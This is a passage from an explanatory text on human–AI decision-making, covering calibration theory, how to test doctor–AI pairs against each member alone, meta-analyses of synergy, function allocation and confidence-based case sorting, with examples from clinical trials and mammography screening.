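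In the first set, A puts the probability of yes at 0.9 for ten questions, and nine of the answers are yes. For the other five, A puts it at 0.4, and two of the answers are yes. A is therefore calibrated, and so is B, whose figures are the same. Working alone, each answers yes at 0.9 and no at 0.4, which gets nine of the ten right and three of the five, or 12 out of 15.

If the pair follows its more confident member, it answers yes to both questions on which A and B disagree, because 0.9 is further from an even chance than 0.4. Both answers are wrong. Averaging gives the same answers, because 0.9 and 0.4 average to 0.65. The pair correctly answers the nine questions on which both gave 0.9 and two of the four on which both gave 0.4, for a total of 11, one fewer than either member alone.

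Answering no whenever the two disagree would fix this and score 13. But with the second set of answers, that rule scores 11 and averaging scores 13, even though the forecasts are the same, both members are still calibrated, and each still gets 12 right alone. Nobody could tell from the forecasts which set of answers was coming.

The theorem extends this to every fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasts into yes-or-no answers. Any such rule does worse than the worst member in some situation, unless it in effect always defers to the same member. The only exceptions are forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, plus a technicality about forecasts of exactly one half.

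This result depends on measuring accuracy by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues point out that if the score is instead the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaging never does worse than the worst member. With the first set of answers, the averaged forecasts have a total squared error of 1.98, compared with 2.10 for either member, but they lead to one more wrong answer.

### How the proof works

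The proof builds a trap for any rule that sometimes contradicts each member. Take a rule that answers yes when A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.4, which contradicts B. Build 32 cases around that disagreement:

- In 3 cases A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.4, and the answer is no.
- In 27 cases A gives 0.9 and B is certain of yes, and the answer is yes.
- In 2 cases A is certain of yes and B gives 0.4, and the answer is yes.

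Both members are calibrated. A assigns a 0.9 probability of yes to 30 cases, of which 27 are yes, and B assigns 0.4 to five cases, of which two are yes. The rule gets the first three cases wrong, so it can score at most 29. A answers yes throughout and also scores 29. B gets the first three right and the last two wrong, and scores 30. The rule therefore scores lower than B, the member it contradicted, and at best ties with A.

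A forecast of 0.4 means that no is more likely than yes, so among the cases that B cannot tell apart, the rule must be wrong more often than B.

If the rule doesn't always follow A, its answer must also differ from A's somewhere. A second group of cases, built around that difference in the same way, makes the rule less accurate than A and at most as accurate as B. When the two groups are combined, both members are still calibrated and the rule is less accurate than either. A rule that also answers yes when A gives 0.4 and B gives 0.9 would score at most 58 out of 64, compared with 59 for each member. Peng and colleagues use the same construction for any forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of members.

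This worst-case result shows that every such rule does badly in some situation, but not how often such situations arise, so it doesn't predict that averaging will usually fail. Still, evidence that each member is well calibrated, however good, cannot guarantee that the pair is safe, so an assessor also has to know something about how the two members' errors are related.

### Ways round the theorem

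One way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to combine judgements whose errors are independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. Two forecasters are independent if, given the true answer, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Their odds then multiply. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a forecast of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, so together they give 6 to 1 in favour of yes. Following the more confident forecaster would then be right. That rule failed with the first set of 15 answers because the errors were not independent. A and B missed the same two yes answers but never gave a false 0.9 to the same question.

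Designers can't assume that a person's and a machine's judgements are independent. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated correlations between the scores that people and image classifiers gave to possible labels. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person and a machine could therefore add more to each other's judgements than two people or two machines could, but their judgements were still far from independent.

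*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since both will mispredict events that nobody could foresee.

Byun and Wilder also work out how much shared error a person can tolerate without knowing exactly how good the AI is. Let δ be the lowest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) that the person is prepared to assume between the AI's signal and the truth. Let γ be the highest covariance that the person thinks possible between the AI's errors and their own. In their basic model, some fixed way of giving the AI positive weight is sure to improve on the person's own forecasts only if

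γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's judgement that is noise)

If a quarter of that variance is noise, the shared error must stay below a quarter of δ. The noise share is smaller for a better expert, so even a little shared error removes the guarantee. Negatively correlated errors always meet the condition if δ is above zero. The guarantee covers only augmentation, because Byun and Wilder compare the pair with the person alone.

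Another way to avoid this problem is to keep a record of how the two members err jointly. Someone who had logged enough earlier cases like the first set of 15 would know that a 0.9 from one member is worthless when the other gives 0.4, and could safely use the rule that scores 13. The record has to cover disagreements specifically. These make up only two of the 15 cases here, so a log of 150 cases would contain about 20.

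Such a record can also show which cases to send to which member. The gains so far are modest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports 89.3% accuracy when people were given the cases on which an AI was least confident, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows why this kind of delegation is hard. The person or system assigning the cases must know where each member is better, but cannot fully learn this when the human member relies on information the system cannot observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient.

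A person and a machine can avoid losing accuracy if one of them makes every decision and the other steps in only when certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that either the person or the algorithm could have the main role while the other corrects obvious mistakes. But "certain" has to mean never wrong, so 95% confidence is not enough. Even if the one stepping in is right in 999 of every 1,000 confident judgements, the two might disagree in only one of those 1,000 cases, and that could be the case where the confident judgement is wrong.

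The crew's rule about the pressurizer had the same weakness, because its good record came only from normal running.

### What the models leave out

A machine's help may change how carefully a person looks, but signal detection models usually treat the person's sensitivity as fixed. Cymek and colleagues suspected that students who checked circuit boards after a robot looked less carefully. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto which suggested that people may examine the evidence more closely after an alert.

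An aid's effect on workload can matter more than its sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that an aid may give a busy operator one more thing to attend to, or may save so much effort that it is worth having even if it is fairly insensitive. Their formula leaves out both effects, as well as time pressure, because the person in the model always has time to weigh both sources. At Three Mile Island, operators decided to cut emergency injection less than two and a half minutes after it started.

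Meyer and Kuchar also assume that events are independent over time and that the operator's gains and losses match those of the whole system. Neither assumption held at Three Mile Island. The crew's first mistake shaped how they interpreted later signs of the leak, and their training had overemphasized the danger of letting the pressurizer fill completely with water, known as "going solid".

Another gap in the theorem is that it assumes calibrated probabilities, which people seldom provide. Nalisnick and colleagues instead assume that a person gives only an answer, without a stated confidence. A doctor who is nearly sure and one who is barely persuaded may therefore write the same diagnosis. They show that even the best combination of that answer with a machine's forecast generally loses some of the information in the person's judgement.

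## Testing the person, the machine and the pair

Theory sets limits on how well a pair can do, but it cannot predict how a particular doctor will do with a particular AI. To find out, a tester gives the same cases to the person alone, the machine alone and the pair, and marks all three against the same answer key. Researchers call each condition an arm of the test.

Most experiments don't test the machine alone, and this omission can change the conclusion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using ordinary resources averaged 75%. Those working with the AI averaged 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second. The AI alone scored 90%. Without that last score, a hospital would conclude that its doctors should use the AI. The AI's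 lead over the pair was not statistically reliable, so the trial shows that the AI helped the clinicians but leaves open whether they improved on the AI.

### Scoring the machine's errors separately

A person can rescue a machine's wrong answers or spoil its right ones, and a single accuracy score mixes the two. Let M be the machine's accuracy and P the pair's. Let r be the share of the machine's wrong answers that the pair gets right, and s the share of its right answers that the pair gets wrong. Then

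P − M = (1 − M) × r − M × s

The pair beats the machine only if r is more than M/(1 − M) times s. For a machine that is right 70% of the time, r must be more than 2.3 times s. At 90% it must be more than nine times s, and at 99% more than 99 times. A person who rescues half the errors of a 99% accurate machine therefore cancels the benefit by spoiling about one in 200 of its right answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give the counts needed to work this out for a real pair. Their system, CORA, uses a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to look up dermatology texts and answer with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. The counts imply these results:

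| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of these decisions. The physicians rescued 31 of its 92 wrong answers and spoiled 67 of its 644 right ones. Their rescue rate was about three times their spoiling rate, but with a machine this accurate, it had to be more than seven times as high for the physicians and CORA together to do better than CORA alone.

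The overall gain of 12 points also includes a loss of 18 points on the questions CORA got wrong. The citations seem to have contributed to this loss. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they saw support. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a question that was confusing for other reasons could have led physicians both to see support and to change their minds. Even so, an assessor who looked only at the average would have had no reason to examine the citations.

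### Choosing the cases and the people

The test cases should roughly match the mix that the pair will meet at work, because the balance between rescued and spoiled answers depends on how often the machine is wrong. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Such questions keep much of the uncertainty and distraction that textbook cases leave out.

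A realistic mix of cases contains few of the failures that matter most. If a machine errs in 1% of cases, a person who judges 200 cases will see about two errors. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, suggest planting known errors in the work and measuring how many of them people detect. Planting too many would distort the test, because people who keep seeing mistakes are likely to check more carefully than they would at work. Cymek and colleagues reduced this problem by having their circuit-board robot make no errors for the first three-quarters of the session. A tester can also measure r and s separately and put the machine's real error rate into the formula. This corrects the result for the number of planted errors, but not for the extra care people may take because of them.

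The people tested should be those who will do the job, with as much experience of the machine as they will have when doing it. Experts may behave differently from novices, but testers shouldn't assume they are immune to bad advice. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% of the time when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. The wrong suggestions affected experienced radiologists less, but still made them less accurate.

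Time limits should match the job too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, which a busy clinic might not have. The tester should measure how long people take, because their own estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial that Margondai and colleagues cite, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

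The machine's score when tested alone also depends on how the test is set up. Wu and colleagues found that instructions asking for complete advice raised the scores of general language models but lowered those of specialised clinical tools. In most diagnosis trials, the AI receives a case that somebody has already written up. If nobody would write up the case in practice, the AI's score is too high a baseline.

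When the same people work with and without the machine, the order can distort the comparison. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then the same cases again with an AI's suggestions, all on one day. Some improvement could come from thinking about a case twice, and the CORA experiment has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each physician different cases in each arm and varying the order of the arms.

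### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose a tester wants to tell a pair that is right 90% of the time from a person who is right 87% of the time. By convention, the test should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call its power. The number of judgements needed in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

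The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the total.

This formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each person judges m cases and their results have a correlation of ρ, the tester must multiply the total number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 cases each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so each arm needs about 4,340 judgements from 145 people instead of 59.

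Similar cases cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases, for a total of 1,100 tasks including the originals, and found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. By the same formula, those tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones. Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few cases. If a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about six percentage points either way, however many doctors take part.

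Comparing each person's answers to the same cases with and without the machine can reduce the number of answers needed. If the machine's help turns 6% of answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, about 780 independent pairs of answers are enough to detect the three-point gain. The tester must then account for any change that comes from seeing a case a second time.

Medical trials are usually designed to detect much larger differences. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculates that 35 physicians per group were needed to detect a 16-point difference, assuming that physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 24 points. With the same spread, detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,000 physicians per group. Trials of the usual size can therefore show that an AI helps doctors, but they often can't settle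 whether the pair does slightly better or worse than the AI alone.

A study needs a separate sample size calculation for the cases where the machine is wrong. Distinguishing a rescue rate of 50% from one of 40% takes about 385 judgements of wrong answers in each arm. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, each arm needs about 3,850 judgements in total.

### Doctors diagnosing with language models

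*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an influential 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In newer trials, AI helps doctors more, but the AI alone still scores highest.

| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
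|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so they do not show a trend. The AI's lead when working alone in the 2025 trial may be due to chance.

The 2024 result may have had more to do with how GPT-4 presented its advice than with how much the physicians told it. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and sorted physicians' messages into four types: the entire case pasted in, selected pieces, a summary in the physician's own words, and short search-like queries. No type was associated with higher scores. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, reports that the format of the AI's advice had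 a large effect. Physicians who saw the standard output or a list of possible diagnoses did not do reliably better than those with no advice.

Wu and colleagues tested treatment plans as well as diagnosis. They gave 101 US physicians six cases each: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to GPT-5.4 raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored below leading language models working alone. Some never used the AI, and those who did sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out its good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

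That is a promising sign of synergy, but the scoring favours long plans. Language models proposed possible actions for each case, and a panel of mostly specialists rated them. A plan lost marks for each action it omitted that the panel had rated appropriate. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generalists may not see all of the listed counselling and follow-up as their job. A physician who deliberately wrote a short plan would therefore score worse than one who copied everything down.

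### What the pooled experiments show

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It used experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers. Their October 2026 update covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. It also accepts experiments that never tested the AI alone, but these can show only augmentation, which means that the pair did better than the person alone.

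| | 2024 | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 tested the AI alone |
| Results measuring augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results measuring synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Average augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. It puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.35 means the pair scores 3.5 points below its better member. The 95% confidence intervals for synergy are −0.39 to −0.07 in the first analysis and −0.52 to −0.18 in the second. Both intervals are entirely below zero, but they overlap too much to show that synergy has become worse.

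Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that the strongest influence on synergy was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Average synergy was +0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason is that a weaker machine leaves more errors for the person to rescue.

Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, though the second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the task. Augmentation was also higher when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for new experiments, because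 they tested many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the factors overlap.

The averages don't reliably predict how any one system will perform. I² measures the share of the variation between results that sampling error cannot explain. For synergy it was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026, so nearly all of the variation reflects real differences in tasks, people, machines or methods. In the update, 8 of the 54 experiments were outliers, and removing them moves the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20.

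Another problem makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. Each experiment compares the pair with whichever member scored higher, and when the two are close, luck helps decide which one that is. Suppose the person and the machine are both truly right 80% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of three points. The higher score will average about 81.7%, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will tend to seem worse. Testers can avoid this by using earlier data to decide which member is better. The problem disappears when one member is clearly better, so it is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

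AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 update. They searched 15,495 records, read the papers that looked relevant and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different company checked another 30. This second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if a sample of 30 papers has no such errors, nearly one in ten of all the papers could still have them. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that different AI models may make similar mistakes, which the second AI would miss.

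The published evidence is a bigger weakness. Only 12% of the experiments tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The update also excludes papers that have not been peer reviewed, so it tends to lag behind the newest models. Research in medicine does support its main finding. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians and found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

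### Pairs that beat both members

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Riedl and Weidmann, reports a more favourable result from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

People gained 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Those gains are augmentation, and the pairs also achieved synergy. People alone did better than Llama alone, so the 16-point gain put that pair above both its members. Adding 24 points to people's own score of 55.5% gives the GPT-4o pair about 80%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. That sum is rough because the gain comes from a statistical model, but Riedl and Weidmann confirm that the pair outperformed GPT-4o.

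Conversation may partly explain why these results differ from the meta-analyses. People who chatted with the AI improved even on questions it could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A person in a chat can question an answer or supply a missing step. They can also ask the AI to try again, so a fair test would give the AI alone the same number of attempts.

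GPT-4o also got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people room to improve on it. The pair could beat it if people were about two and a half times as likely to rescue a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If a newer model answered 95% of the same questions correctly, people would have only one error in 20 to rescue, and the pair could beat the model only if they were more than 19 times as likely to rescue a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

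## Dividing the work between person and machine

When a test shows that people do better on some cases and the machine on others, the designer can try to give each the cases it handles better. Dividing work this way, called function allocation, used to rest on general ideas about what people and machines are good at, but designers can now measure much of what each does well.

### Lists, levels and stages

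At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew alone had to notice that the relief valve had stuck open and then close the block valve. This one task is enough to explain the older methods of dividing work between person and machine.

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked "What should men do and what should machines do?" in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, when they planned research for American air traffic control. Their answer, which became known as Fitts's list, was that people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines are better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. By this list, an instrument should watch the temperature of the drain pipe all night, and a person should make sense of a combination of readings that nobody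 has seen before. Fitts and colleagues also thought people were very poor at monitoring machines and suggested that machines should do most of the monitoring, whereas supervisory control gives that job to people.

The list compares whole kinds of ability, so it doesn't help when a machine reads some X-rays better than a doctor and others worse. It also assigns each job entirely to the person or the machine. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced that choice with a scale of ten levels of automation. At a low level, a computer would list the possible responses to a hot drain pipe. At successively higher levels, it would recommend closing the block valve, close it if the crew agreed, or close it unless the crew objected within a set time. At the top level, it would close the valve without asking or telling anyone. Emergency injection was already high on this scale,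 because the pumps started by themselves and the crew could only step in afterwards.

A machine can also do one part of a task completely and another part not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation:

- acquiring information (measuring the temperature of the drain pipe)
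- analysing it (concluding that the relief valve is open)
- choosing an action (deciding to close the block valve)
- carrying it out (moving the valve).

The plant measured the pipe's temperature automatically but left the crew to analyze the reading and decide what to do. A computer that combined the high temperature with the falling pressure and reported a leak might have been enough, even if it couldn't operate any valves.

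Critics usually object that these schemes treat a task as if it stayed the same whoever did it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills, so counting who does what misses its main effects. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) If a computer closes the block valve, the crew no longer have to find the leak, but they have to know that the computer might act, notice when it has, and work out whether it was right. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves accept this point, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

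Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along. That is a good question, but someone still has to decide whether the valve closes automatically. The objection does rule out judging a division of work by how well people and machines did the old job. The designer has to measure how well people do the job that the division leaves them.

### What more automation does to people

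Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level, at a later stage or at more stages. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rises with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it falls with every step.

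| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to help while it works and to hurt when it stops working. The workload result just misses the usual standard for statistical reliability. "Awareness of the situation" means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so their measure of awareness partly overlaps with their measure of performance.

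The losses were sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people familiar enough with the situation to take over. They recommend leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. They also found no middle level below which automation brings benefits without drawbacks.

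This guidance is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. Rank correlations measure how consistently results go in one direction, not how large the losses are. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they believe differ in kind from simple ones. The breakdowns in the experiments were also complete, so people had to take over by hand. At Three Mile Island, the injection pumps were working when the crew cut them back, so these experiments provide little evidence about that decision.

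### Sorting cases by the machine's confidence

Levels and stages divide the steps of a task. A designer can also divide the cases, letting the machine settle some alone and sending the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to work out which cases should go to the machine and which to people.

Their method applies to yes-or-no questions on which an AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see the estimate x. An AI working alone gives whichever answer it thinks more likely, so it is right with probability

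max(x, 1 − x)

When the machine estimates a 0.9 probability that the answer is yes, it answers yes and is right 90% of the time. It is equally accurate at an estimate of 0.1, because it then answers no. For each estimate x, the designer compares the machine's accuracy, max(x, 1 − x), with people's accuracy on the same cases, V(x). The designer automates the cases where the machine's accuracy is higher and gives the others to people.

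Suppose an AI gives an estimate of 0.9 for 100 statements and 0.55 for another 100, and people who see these estimates get 84 and 64 right. (The figures for people are invented.)

| Who decides | Right at x = 0.9 | Right at x = 0.55 | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 90 | 55 | 145 |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 84 | 64 | 148 |
| The AI at 0.9, people at 0.55 | 90 | 64 | 154 |

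Sorting the cases beats both alternatives, even though neither the people nor the AI has improved. Someone who used the AI's estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI, since they could always give the answer it rates as more likely. So people are misusing the estimate wherever their accuracy, V(x), is below the AI's, max(x, 1 − x).

V(x) also addresses part of Dekker and Woods's objection. It measures people's accuracy after they have seen the AI's estimate, so if a confident estimate makes them lazy, the figure already includes the drop in accuracy, even if nobody knows what caused it.

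The same curve shows how precise the estimates given to people should be. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 in half the cases and 0.7 in the other half. Giving people these figures produces the average of V(0.3) and V(0.7), while blurring both into 0.5 produces V(0.5). If the graph of V(x) sags in the middle, the exact figures are always at least as good. If confident estimates discourage effort, the curve can bend the other way, and then some blurring helps.

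All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases they are given. If that is true, a designer can measure V(x) once and calculate the result of any way of sorting the cases.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues first measured V(x) with 1,501 people in the United States. Each person judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o's estimate shown beside each statement. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and earned 35 cents for every right answer.

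People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but people did worse than the AI whenever its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When the estimate was 0.5, where the AI can only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

The researchers then used the curve to design five policies and tried them on new participants, each of whom judged statements under all five.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
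|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

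The measured figure for each of the top two policies combines people's answers on the cases they saw with the AI's known accuracy on the rest.

When people made every decision with the AI's help, they did about three and a half points better than without it but a point worse than the AI alone. This pattern, called augmentation with negative synergy, was the most common result in the pooled experiments. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about on its own, the same people and AI together did 1.6 points better than the AI alone.

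Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, since an estimate near 0.5 gives people little information. Sorting also saved a lot of time. People spent about 45 seconds on each statement when they decided everything with the exact estimate. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI settled, that fell to 20 seconds when people saw the estimate on their share and 16 when they did not. For this task, the version with no communication between person and machine looks like the better choice.

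The predictions were good, but people without the AI did better than the curve implied, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. That breaks the assumption behind the method, though it did not change which policy was best in this experiment.

### Why people under-used a confident AI

Agarwal and colleagues found that people's main error was trusting themselves too much, rather than distrusting the AI. Statements that participants rated as certainly false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that perfect use of both the participants' own information and the AI's would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting overconfidence in their own information would have gained 1.7 of those points, and correcting neglect of the AI only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than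 when its rating favored neither answer, but this seems to have done only modest harm.

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but using it did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists judged their own ability about right but gave the AI's reading too little weight. They also treated that reading as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they saw. When the AI's estimate was uncertain, seeing it made them less accurate.

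Showing the AI's assessment of uncertain cases barely helped the fact-checkers and worsened the radiologists' performance. Designers shouldn't assume that showing it is harmless.

### Substituting a 2026 model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later replaced its estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and recalculated the results on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%, a gain of less than half a percentage point. People would beat the AI only narrowly on most of the statements sent to them, because those statements would lie near the edge of the range where people do better.

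If people decided everything with the newer model's estimates in front of them, accuracy would be 83.0%, well below the model alone. The 83.0% is calculated from the 2024 curve. Nobody has tested people with the newer model, and they may respond differently to an AI they know to be better. The model's real accuracy is probably higher than measured, because when the researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

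### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested sorting with real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It assigned about 106,000 women at random to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's examinations went to a single reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks.

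The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

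| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 could be chance. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That met the trial's goal, which was to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse.

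The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. These percentages are the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers may have been caught early and would have surfaced in a later round. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those raises the percentage without helping anyone. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Its lead researcher, Kristina Lång, says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that later screening rounds still need study.

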